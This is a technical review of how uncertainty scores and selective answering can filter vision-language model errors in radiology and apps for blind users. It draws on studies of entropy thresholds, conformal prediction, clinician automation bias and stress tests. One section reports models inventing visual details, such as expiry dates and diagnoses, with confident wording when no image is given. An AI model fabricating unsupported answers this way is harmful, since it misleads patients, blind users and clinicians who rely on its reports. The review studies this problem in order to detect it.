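Wienholt and colleagues applied two thresholds to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models. They used 500 questions from VQA-Med 2019, a public test based on teaching images, and 206 images from routine examinations, for which four radiologists had agreed on the diagnosis. They withheld questions whose discrete semantic entropy over 15 answers was above 0.6 or above 0.3, which are roughly half and a quarter of the maximum.

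The accuracy reported for each of the two datasets gives the number of right and wrong answers:

| Model and threshold | Questions answered | Coverage | Accuracy | Errors released | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 706 | 100% | 51.7% | 341 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 499 | 70.7% | 65.9% | 170 | 36 |
| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 334 | 47.3% | 76.3% | 79 | 110 |
| GPT-4.1, none | 706 | 100% | 54.8% | 319 | 0 |
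| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 626 | 88.7% | 60.4% | 248 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 499 | 70.7% | 68.3% | 158 | 46 |

Two of these percentages differ from the paper's own. For the combined data, the paper gives 62.9% for GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.6 and 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at 0.3. But its results for the separate datasets add up to 329 and 341 right answers out of 499, or 65.9% and 68.3%. The gains it lists, 14.2 and 13.5 percentage points, also imply these higher figures, so the printed accuracies are probably typing errors. Both figures appear in the preprint that Wienholt and colleagues released in October 2025 and in the version they published in *European Radiology* in February 2026. The journal does not appear to have issued a correction. Anyone who quotes the abstract will understate the benefit for GPT-4.1.

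With the stricter threshold, GPT-4o's accuracy rises by almost 25 points, and the filter catches 262 of its 341 errors. The filter still releases the other 79, so nearly one in four released answers is wrong. It also withholds 110 of the model's correct answers, or about 30%.

If an error counts as much as 20 reviews and the radiologist is always right, releasing every answer is equivalent to 6,820 reviews. The 0.3 threshold reduces this total to 1,952, but having the radiologist answer all 706 questions reduces it to 706. Among the options in the table for GPT-4o, the 0.3 threshold gives the lowest total when an error counts as much as about 1.8 to 4.2 reviews, but few diagnostic errors do so little harm.

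Wienholt and colleagues reported a cost of $0.72 per question for GPT-4o. At that rate, filtering the whole test would cost about $508, or $1.52 for each answer released at a threshold of 0.3. The filter adds little delay because the calls can run in parallel, taking about six seconds in all, compared with three for a single answer.

A threshold on entropy can also withhold the answer that looks more reliable. Suppose the model is sampled 15 times on each of two questions. On the first, nine samples name one diagnosis and six name another, so the entropy is 0.29. On the second, 12 samples agree and the other three each name something different, so the entropy is 0.31. A threshold between these values would release the first answer and withhold the second, even though agreement is 60% on the first and 80% on the second. A hospital that mainly cares whether the leading answer is right might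 do better with a threshold on sample consistency, which would rank the second answer higher.

### Where the filter failed

The VQA-Med questions fall into four types of 125 questions each. They ask which imaging method produced the picture (the modality), in which plane it was taken, which organ it shows, and what abnormality is visible. The accuracies before and after filtering at 0.3 were:

| Question type | GPT-4o, all 125 | GPT-4o, kept | GPT-4.1, all 125 | GPT-4.1, kept |
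|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | 81.6% | 84.2% of 114 | 83.2% | 85.2% of 115 |
| Plane | 71.2% | 79.0% of 105 | 76.0% | 77.8% of 117 |
| Organ | 69.6% | 77.3% of 75 | 80.8% | 83.6% of 110 |
| Abnormality | 13.6% | 36.4% of 11 | 12.8% | 9.7% of 31 |

On abnormality questions, filtering slightly lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy. The model got only 3 of the 31 remaining questions right, so 28 confident errors passed the stricter threshold. This sample is too small to show that low entropy makes an answer less likely to be correct on such questions, but it gives no reason to think that low entropy makes it more likely. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell on the CT scans from routine examinations, from 35% to 20%, although only five questions remained after filtering.

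Much of the overall gain comes from answering fewer questions of the hardest type. The filter removed 114 of GPT-4o's 125 abnormality questions, which the model nearly always got wrong, but only 11 modality questions. If accuracy within each type had stayed the same, this change in the mix of questions would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy on VQA-Med from 59.0% to 72.6%. The actual figure was 79.0%, so the change in mix accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement.

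A simple rule that needs no sampling would have been more accurate here than the entropy filter. If GPT-4.1 refused every abnormality question and answered the rest, it would answer 375 questions with 80.0% accuracy, whereas the entropy filter answered 373 with 76.1% accuracy. The comparison slightly favours the simple rule, which was chosen after seeing the results, but a developer could learn the same thing from a small labelled sample. Under this rule, though, the radiologist would get no information about what is wrong with the patient, only the organ and the plane, which a radiologist can see at a glance.

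### Why a threshold does not transfer

A threshold of 0.3 filters GPT-4o more strictly than GPT-4.1, because the two models vary their answers by different amounts at the same temperature. It let GPT-4o answer 47% of the questions and GPT-4.1 answer 71%. GPT-4o was more accurate at that threshold, but when each model answered 499 questions, GPT-4.1 was right 68.3% of the time and GPT-4o 65.9%. Accuracy also depended on the task, as 85% of GPT-4.1's released answers were correct on modality questions and only 10% on abnormality questions.

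Wienholt and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.3 for diagnostic support and 0.6 for lower-risk screening with a person involved, but they also advise setting the threshold separately for each model and application, using labelled questions kept aside. They present the study as a proof of concept and say that a radiologist must check the outputs before anyone acts on them in safety-critical work. Their images were also easier to handle than a real examination, because someone had already picked the most informative slice of each three-dimensional scan.

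A developer can sort the labelled answers by uncertainty, calculate the error rate in each range of scores, and stop releasing answers at the score where that rate rises above the limit from the cost rule. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate of the released answers is below 5%, the developer needs 59 labelled answers with no errors, or 93 with one error. Trying many thresholds on the same questions makes it likely that one of them looks good by luck, so the final check should use new questions.

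### Conformal prediction for multiple-choice questions

Another approach, conformal prediction, starts from the error rate that the developer will accept. It returns a set of answers instead of one, and makes the set large enough to contain the right answer with at least a stated probability. Papers on this method call that probability "coverage". Other papers use the same word for the share of questions answered, so coverage figures from different papers may not be comparable.

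Kostumov, Nutfullin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, applied the method to more than 20 models that are now old. It works as follows for multiple-choice questions:

1. Collect *n* questions with known answers. For each, compute one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
2. Sort these values from lowest to highest. If α is the acceptable miss rate, take the value at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
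3. For a new question, include every option for which one minus its probability is at or below the cut-off.

Suppose there are nine labelled questions and α is 20%. The model gave the right options probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The answer set for a new question therefore contains every option with a probability of at least 0.30:

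| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Answer set |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | A |
| 0.48, 0.37, 0.10, 0.05 | A and B |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | Empty |

A system could release the first answer and refer the other two questions. An empty set indicates great uncertainty, so a program that treats small sets as confident needs a separate rule for empty ones. Kostumov and colleagues also used a second version, which adds up the probabilities of all options at least as likely as the right one and tends to avoid empty sets.

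The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, its value is equally likely to fall at any of the ten positions in the combined order. In eight cases out of ten it falls at or below the cut-off, and the set then contains the right answer. This holds regardless of how the model works or how good its probabilities are, although the sets are larger for a poor model.

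The guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the labelled ones. More precisely, it assumes that the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the hospital buys a new scanner or starts sending the model children's X-rays, the guarantee no longer holds.

Even without such a change, the guarantee covers only the average. Suppose the target is 90%, and the set contains the right answer for 95% of 90 easy questions and 45% of 10 hard ones. The average is 90%, but the sets leave out the right answer for more than half of the hard questions. The method also doesn't guarantee that single-option sets are right 90% of the time. Suppose 60 of 100 sets have one option and 52 of those are right, while 38 of the other 40 sets contain the right answer. The total is again 90 out of 100, but 13% of the answers the system would release are wrong, well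 above the 5% limit in the earlier example.

Kostumov and colleagues aimed for answer sets that contained the correct option 90% of the time on five datasets of image questions. They used half of each dataset as the labelled questions and half for the test. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". All ten models in their main comparison reached the target on every dataset, but often with large answer sets. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, was right 72.9% of the time and its answer sets averaged 2.36 options, so a system that released only single-option sets would probably have referred a large share of the questions.

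More accurate models did not always have smaller sets. On diagrams from school science, Monkey-Chat answered 68.0% of questions correctly and its sets averaged 3.19 options, while a smaller model, MoE-LLaVA, answered 55.8% correctly and averaged 2.92. A developer who chose Monkey-Chat for its accuracy would therefore have had to handle more doubtful options.

Kostumov and colleagues also found that set size did not correlate with calibration error, and took this as a reason not to use calibration error to measure uncertainty. That seems to be a mistake, because the two measure different things. A weak model whose probabilities match its accuracy should have large sets and a low calibration error, as they found for Qwen-VL-Chat. The cost rule depends on the calibrated probability.

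### A guarantee for each question

Conformal prediction can meet its coverage target overall but fall far below it for some groups. *Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data* (Tian and Shen, 2026) reports an example from US medical spending records, where the standard method returns a range of amounts instead of a set of options. At a 90% target, the ranges contained the true amount 90% of the time overall, but only 15% of the time in the worst of ten groups.

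The paper's own method, generative score inference (GSI), is designed to meet the target for each input separately. It measures how far the model's past answers were from verified ones, then trains a second model, usually a diffusion model like those used to generate images, to predict the likely spread of those distances for a given input. For a new input, GSI draws 1,000 distances from the second model and uses them to set the range. On the spending records, GSI raised the figure for the worst group to 80% and made the ranges about a fifth narrower.

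To detect hallucinations, GSI estimates the chance that an answer lies further from the truth than an allowed distance, and flags the answer if that chance exceeds a limit. The developer sets this limit using separate labelled questions, so that the method flags no more than, for example, 5% of acceptable answers. Tian and Shen tested GSI on 293 text questions answered by Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), after using 1,040 for training and 140 to set the limit. At the false-alarm rates that matter in practice, GSI caught more hallucinations than semantic entropy did. On new questions, GSI took 67 seconds and semantic entropy took four hours, because GSI doesn't need repeated answers.

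Tian and Shen also tested whether the method could pick out photographs that BLIP, an older image model, had captioned well. It found more of them than a competing method did at the same rate of wrong selections. They did not test image questions, so the method's value for a radiology assistant or an app for blind users is still unknown.

Their definition of a good answer is also too loose for such uses. They counted a caption as acceptable if its word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) was above 0.3, so an answer that names the wrong side of the brain could easily pass. For the text questions, they used embedding similarity with the same cut-off. GSI was trained to predict these measures, while semantic entropy was fitted to them only with a simple conversion, so part of GSI's lead may come from that training.

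The guarantee is weaker than that of standard conformal prediction because it holds only up to the error of the second model. This error shrinks as the data grow, but a developer cannot observe it directly for a single question. Tian and Shen therefore add a correction using further labelled data. They also acknowledge that the method needs verified answers to past questions that are representative of future ones. A hospital with years of audited reports might have them, but someone launching a new app probably doesn't.

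### How people respond to referrals

All the calculations so far assume that the AI does not affect the reviewer's decisions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and the clinicians decided which of these to treat.

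Each clinician did three cases without AI and six with it. The AI was a predictive model that used chest X-rays, laboratory results and other patient data, not a vision-language model. One group saw all of its predictions. The other group was not shown the wrong predictions or a few of the right ones, and instead saw a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Clinicians in this group had to acknowledge beforehand that a deferral did not reveal whether the AI had predicted that the patient had the condition.

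In cases the AI got wrong, clinicians working without it made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Seeing the wrong prediction lowered this to 50%. Withholding the prediction recovered part of this loss, which supports selective answering, but clinicians then left conditions untreated significantly more often than when they worked without AI, particularly if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

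The reason for the shift isn't clear. Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it wasn't one. A hospital that uses the cost rule should measure how often reviewers err after a referral, because they may err more often than they do without AI.

The referral message also affects how accurately people judge. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested different messages with data from wildlife conservation. People were significantly more accurate when they were told that the system had deferred but were not shown the AI's prediction. This fits the drop from 62% to 50% among the clinicians who saw wrong predictions, and is another reason to show a radiologist the scan before the model's answer.

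Much less is known about how radiologists treat the answers that pass. A radiologist who knows that a filter has removed the uncertain answers may check the rest less carefully, even though nearly a quarter of them were wrong with GPT-4o at the 0.3 threshold. Wienholt and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it to future user studies. Jabbour and colleagues could not measure it because their filter withheld every wrong prediction. A hospital could test for it by adding cases with known answers, including some that the model gets confidently wrong, to both the released and the referred cases. It could then compare how many mistakes its radiologists miss in each group with how many they miss when reading the same kinds of scan without the model.

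## Testing whether uncertainty rises when the evidence is removed or spoiled

An uncertainty score can be reliably higher for a model's wrong answers than for its right ones on ordinary questions, yet fail to rise when the evidence disappears. To test for this, a researcher changes a question or its image so that a sensible person would be less sure of the answer, then compares the scores before and after. For example, cropping the dose out of a photograph of a medicine box should raise the model's uncertainty about the dose.

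Scores based on sampled answers are harder to compare because they vary from one sample to the next. Wang and colleagues measured this variation by splitting the ten answers to each unchanged question into two halves. On their four main models, the second half had the higher score in 45% to 48% of cases, not 50%, because the two halves sometimes tied. An edit that raises the score in 50% of cases therefore has almost no effect.

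The edit must also weaken the evidence. If it only replaces one clear answer with another, a good model's uncertainty need not rise.

### When the right option is missing

Fazla and colleagues altered the multiple-choice medical questions from their main comparison in two ways. In one version, they added the option "None of the options is correct" and left the right answer in place. In the other, they replaced the right answer with that option, which then became the right choice.

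Adding the option lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points across the 12 models. Replacing the right answer lowered it by 12.3 to 32.7 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, fell from 42.2% to 9.5%. Average uncertainty rarely rose to match. The table gives the changes in accuracy and in uncertainty measured by sample consistency, both in points out of 100:

| Model | Accuracy, option added | Uncertainty, option added | Accuracy, right answer replaced | Uncertainty, right answer replaced |
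|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | −6.5 | +22.1 | −12.3 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −6.8 | +18.3 | −15.6 | +11.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | −2.0 | +11.9 | −27.6 | +6.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −2.5 | +9.5 | −26.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −1.5 | +4.0 | −32.7 | −1.5 |

On all five models, adding an option raised uncertainty more than replacing one, even though it reduced accuracy less. Fazla and colleagues point out that an extra option naturally increases uncertainty, since the answers can differ in more ways. Replacing an option leaves the number of options unchanged. Sample consistency therefore seems to respond more to an extra plausible option than to the absence of a correct one, which is the opposite of what a safety check needs.

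Qwen2.5-VL-72B is a partial exception. Its sample consistency score rose by 11.3 points, almost as much as accuracy fell, and still ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of about 0.68. Label likelihood was this model's best score on the ordinary questions, with an AUROC of 0.72, but that fell to 0.60. A developer who chose a score from the ordinary results alone would have picked label likelihood, even though sample consistency worked better when answers were missing.

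Some scores may not rise because they compare the options only with each other, so a poor option can still get a high probability if the others are worse. Suppose a model gives three options 60%, 30% and 10%, and the first one is right. If "None of the options is correct" replaces the right answer and the model gives it almost no probability, the other two options keep the same proportions and rise to about 75% and 25%. The entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.56, so the model looks more certain even though the right answer has been removed.

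High uncertainty isn't always the right reaction to these questions, since a specialist would choose "None of the options is correct" without hesitation. But even the best models got fewer than a third of them right, so most of their answers were wrong but given with nearly the usual confidence. The models may also tend to avoid the "none" option whatever the question, since Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL hardly ever chose a similar one. Even then, a model with no good alternative should have spread its answers over the other options.

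### Predicting which answers will change

More encouragingly, Fazla and colleagues found in the same experiment that a model's uncertainty on the original version of a question helped predict which of its correct answers would become wrong. The best AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL-72B was about 0.80 when they added the "none" option and 0.65 when they replaced the right answer. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the figures were 0.77 and 0.63.

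This result is compatible with the finding that uncertainty barely rises, because it concerns how the scores ranked the answers before the change, not how high the scores were afterward. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers, 50 with an uncertainty of 0.1 and 50 with 0.3. After the change, 15 of the first group and 35 of the second become wrong, but every score stays the same. Average uncertainty is still 0.20 although half the answers are now wrong, so the score did not signal the errors. The original scores still separate the answers that became wrong from those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.70.

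When uncertainty is high, the model ranks its answer only slightly above the alternatives, so a small disturbance can change it. Wrong answers were also more likely to become right when their uncertainty was high.

A hospital could use the original uncertainty scores to choose which questions to ask again in a different form, but the scores alone would be a poor basis for deciding which answers to trust when the right option might be missing. Some scores ranked the answers backwards. On MedGemma-27B, a score based on the least likely token had an AUROC of 0.35, so the answers that changed usually had lower uncertainty than those that stayed right. Fazla and colleagues do not consider the signal reliable enough to predict whether an individual answer will change.

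### When there is no image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models questions about images without giving them any image. Their test set, Phantom-0, covers 20 categories across medicine, science, technical subjects and everyday scenes. They call an answer a mirage if it describes visual details without expressing doubt or acknowledging that the image is missing.

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in evaluations, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. The invented details included licence plates and expiry dates. If a photograph fails to upload, an app could therefore give a blind user a made-up expiry date for a box of tablets.

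Models can also get many test questions right this way. On six widely used tests, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Chance accounts for some of this, because random guessing gets 25% on a test with four options, which is 42% of the accuracy of a model that scores 60% with the images. In the study's most extreme result, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, with the images removed. On new questions from the same set, it outperformed all the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Chance can't explain that result, so the wording of the questions must contain strong clues to the answers.

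The wording of the prompt also affects the results. GPT-5.1 did much worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when the prompt implied that there was one. They think that an instruction to guess makes the model more cautious. If so, a test that tells the model that the image is missing will make it look safer than it is after a failed upload, when the prompt doesn't mention the problem.

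The study looked for doubt in the wording of single answers and did not test sampling-based scores, which could still be high when every answer sounds certain. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, including a chest X-ray, a brain MRI and a photograph of skin. They asked 200 times for each kind. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common overall, including melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. Semantic entropy would probably be high for answers this varied, so a system could use it to withhold them.

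Resampling would help less when the text points to one answer. A model without an image might answer yes every time to "Is there evidence of pneumonia?", and the entropy would be zero. Models keep some accuracy without images, which suggests that many test questions have such cues. Questions from real users may have fewer, but a referral note that mentions a cough and a fever could have the same effect.

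Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image. Suppose nine of ten answers about a scan are "pneumonia" and one is "normal", and the split is the same without the scan. Semantic entropy is 0.33 both times, so the model looks fairly certain, but the comparison shows that the scan made no difference. This check finds answers that the image does not support, some of which will still be correct. It also doubles the number of runs.

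In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used a similar comparison to look for signs of the problem inside open models. They labelled a model's answer to a question with an image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model instead objected that the image was missing. They then trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the model's internal values.

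To stop the classifiers from relying on the topic, they built pairs of answers about the same image from slightly reworded versions of one question. Guessing would be right half the time on these pairs. A standard linear classifier reached 72% on the 2-billion-parameter Ovis2.5 but only 61% on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A classifier that used the difference between the two members of a pair reached 92% and 77%, but a deployed system has only one answer, so it can't compute that difference. The labels are also uncertain, because a model may use the image properly and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it.

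Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the model answers from the wording alone, and sometimes it builds an internal picture of something that isn't there. Removing clues from the text would help only with the first. They present this as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work.

### Spoiling the image or the question

A less drastic experiment in VLM-UQBench covers only the part of the image that matters. Wang and colleagues used an image-text model to find the region that a question refers to, darkened that region and sampled ten new answers. They also tried other changes to the image and the question. The table shows how often uncertainty rose, averaged over three scores that measure disagreement between samples:

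| Change | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 80% | 61% | 73% | 71% |
| Relevant region darkened | 62% | 57% | 64% | 58% |
| Question changed to ask about something not visible | 64% | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Question made subjective | 80% | 80% | 72% | 74% |
| Question made ambiguous | 55% | 54% | 54% | 52% |
| Words shuffled | 58% | 55% | 50% | 55% |

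Darkening the relevant region raised uncertainty in roughly six cases out of ten, while resampling alone raised it in a little under five. The scores respond to missing evidence, but not reliably on an individual question. On every model, adding noise to the whole image raised the scores more often than darkening did. A score that closely tracked the evidence should react strongly to hiding the object in question, so this result is another sign that sampling-based scores partly measure sensitivity to noise.

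However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the noise was very strong and nobody measured how often the darkening hid the part of the image needed to answer the question. If the tool picked the wrong region, the answer was still visible, and there was no reason for the model's uncertainty to rise.

Even a reliable rise in uncertainty would be of little use if it happened on questions that the model still answered correctly. Wang and colleagues tested this with computer-generated scenes of simple objects, for which a program supplies the right answer. On counting questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 88% of the clear images, but blurring the images turned 54% of its answers from right to wrong. Across all models, uncertainty scores and changes, the rise in uncertainty separated the answers that became wrong from the rest with a median AUROC of only 0.60.

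The score's level on the spoiled input did better, at 0.69. This is useful because a deployed system usually receives only the blurred photograph, with no clear copy for comparison. The result also shows a limit of stress tests. They show whether a score reacts, but a developer still has to check separately whether its level on poor inputs identifies the wrong answers.

Technical faults can look like a signal in these tests. In the main analysis, the change in score had a median AUROC of 0.66 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. But 80% of the answers that became wrong came from replies that the model's output limit had cut short. Without those replies, the median fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

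Some methods turn the removal of evidence into a score. VAUQ, which Wang and colleagues included in their comparison, hides the parts of the image that carry most weight in the model and measures how the entropy of its answer changes:

$$U = H-\alpha\,(H_{\text{mask}}-H)$$

Here *H* is the entropy with the full image, $H_{\text{mask}}$ is the entropy with those parts hidden, and α sets the weight of the difference between them. Suppose *H* is 1 bit and α is 0.5. If hiding the parts raises the entropy to 2 bits, the model was relying on them, and the score drops to 0.5. If the entropy stays at 1 bit, the score stays at 1, even though the entropy with the full image is the same in both cases.

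On Gemma 4 12B, VAUQ separated poor images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.79 for entropy alone. Hiding random parts of the image of the same size gave 0.85, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the important parts. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VAUQ gained only 0.02 over entropy alone.

### Doubt about the image, the question or both

VLM-UQBench also includes real questions with a known source of doubt, taken from VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people. Five people had already marked why answers to each question might differ, and Wang and colleagues used their votes to select three groups. In the image group, at least four of the five blamed a poor photograph. In the question group, at least three called the question invalid or subjective. In the combined group, all five agreed either that the question could refer to several things or that the answer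 was not in the picture. Of the 122 distinct items in the combined group, 113 contain ambiguous references, like the question about the two mugs.

The benchmark now covers nine models. The table shows how well semantic entropy separates each group from clean questions on eight of them, alongside two figures for the image group. One is the AUROC that answer length achieves by itself, and the other is the share of poor photographs about which the model refused to answer:

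| Model | Image | Question | Combined | Answer length alone, image group | Refusals, image group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 71% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 51% |
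| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 63% |

Semantic entropy detected vague or subjective questions best on most models. The combined group was the hardest to detect on every model except Gemma. A plausible reason is that when an image shows two mugs, for example, a model can settle on one and answer about it every time. The samples then agree, even though the person may have meant the other mug.

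No single score worked best everywhere. Semantic entropy usually did best on the open models, but on Google's closed models a simple measure of word overlap between the samples beat it in eight of nine comparisons. BICR, a small network trained partly by comparing visible and blind images, reached 0.90 for poor images and 0.89 for poor questions on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only 0.54 for the combined group. An app that relied on BICR would often ask for a better photograph when one was needed, but would rarely detect that the photograph showed two mugs.

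Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave the most erratic results. Chun and colleagues had found that a similar question was among the best ways to detect wrong answers. But on Gemma, the score had an AUROC of 0.29 for poor images, meaning the model was usually more confident about them than about clean ones. Adding the instruction "Answer with a short phrase" to the original prompt raised the AUROC to 0.79. Developers should test such a score with the exact prompt users will see.

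The last two columns show a more general problem. On Gemma and two of the Gemini models, the number of words in the answer was a better detector of poor photographs than semantic entropy. These models often refuse to answer when a photograph is poor, and refusals tend to differ in length from ordinary answers. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best sampling-based score for the image group fell to 0.67 on Gemma and 0.51 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini figure depends on the correction method, and others gave 0.66 and 0.73.

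A refusal is a sensible response to an unreadable label, but the system can recognise a refusal from its text and withhold it without an uncertainty score. The score is useful when the model tries to answer, so a developer should also calculate the AUROC without the refusals. On InternVL3.5-8B, which refused only 8% of the poor photographs, the best score kept an AUROC of 0.85 after the correction, so it was detecting something other than length.

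### Ambiguous and unanswerable versions of the same question

Comparing groups of questions can hide differences between the questions in them, so a stricter test compares two versions of the same question. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn clear questions into ambiguous ones, uncertainty rose in only 52% to 55% of cases on the four main models, about as often as when they shuffled the words. The rise exceeded sampling noise in only one of eight comparisons (four models on two sets of images).

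The rewritten questions may partly explain this apparently serious failure. No person checked them, and some may still have had an obvious meaning after the edit. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the computer-generated scenes, where they could ensure that several objects fitted the description. For example, "What colour is the large cube?" becomes ambiguous if "large" is removed and the scene contains cubes of several colours. On Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of cases in which uncertainty rose was 28 percentage points higher for these edits than for edits that kept the answer the same.

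Sampling-based scores can therefore detect obvious ambiguity, at least in simple scenes. It is still unclear how well they detect subtler ambiguity in everyday photographs. To find out, researchers would need people to confirm that each edited question has more than one reasonable reading.

*CertainlyUncertain*, a benchmark that Chandu, Li and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, uses paired questions on a much larger scale. It has about 178,000 items in contrastive pairs, in which one version of a question has an answer and a close variant does not. Its taxonomy divides uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric, with finer categories under each. Wang and colleagues object that this division doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from the image or the question.

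Pairs make it easy to see whether a score responds to the change, because the topic and most of the wording stay the same. But a score can rise in every pair and still be hard to use. Suppose it is 0.1 and 0.5 for the answerable versions of two questions, and 0.2 and 0.6 for the unanswerable versions. A threshold of 0.3 would release an answer to one unanswerable question and withhold an answer to one answerable question. A system needs a single threshold for all its questions, so a developer should also check how well the score separates answerable from unanswerable questions across the whole set. The AUROC measures this separation, and it is 0.75 in this example.

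Chandu and colleagues also introduced a metric that weights accuracy by the model's confidence. Ordinary accuracy counts all correct answers equally, regardless of confidence, so the metric adds information about how useful the confidence is. However, a higher value could come from better answers or from better-placed confidence. Only comparing the scores within each pair shows whether the model became less sure when the answer disappeared.

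### Adding misleading text

Evidence can also be spoiled by adding something false. At EMNLP 2025, Dang and colleagues reported that 12 open models changed 65% of their previously correct answers after receiving misleading information. Users can supply such information by accident. For example, a blind person might hold up a box of another medicine and ask, "This is the paracetamol, isn't it?"

To interpret a figure like this, a developer needs to know how often answers change without the misleading text. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, a second run after a correct answer will be wrong 20% of the time by chance. Random variation is unlikely to explain a rate of 65%, because the model would have to be wrong on most second runs after being right on the first.

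The 65% figure measures changed answers and does not show whether uncertainty rose. If every prompt contained the misleading text, sampling would detect the conflict only if the model's answers sometimes followed the picture and sometimes the text. A model that always followed the text would give the same wrong answer ten times, so its uncertainty score would be low when the user most needs a warning. A system could ask the question once more in neutral words, such as "What is in this box?", and withhold both answers if they differ.

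Some changes of answer are justified. If a user says that a scan belongs to a child, that information is relevant, and perhaps the model should change its answer. The test is informative only when the added text is false and the image is clear enough to show this.

### How far the results cover the models of 2026

Of these five tests, only VLM-UQBench includes models from 2026, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The only closed model in the removed-option test is the older GPT-4.1-Mini. The newest models that Asadi and colleagues name, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, and the studies of unanswerable questions and misleading text are older. None of the five tests includes a 2026 flagship model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

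The newer models may behave differently, and they have not necessarily improved. Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model could produce more mirages than earlier ones. Refusals, which affect several of these tests, also vary greatly even among models of similar age.

The simplest test works on any model that returns text. A developer sends the model 100 typical questions without their images, doesn't mention that anything is missing, and samples ten answers to each. The developer then counts the questions on which the model invents an answer and the uncertainty score is low enough for the system to release it. If there are none, the true rate for similar questions is probably below 3%. If there are many, the system needs a separate check that an image has arrived before it uses the score.
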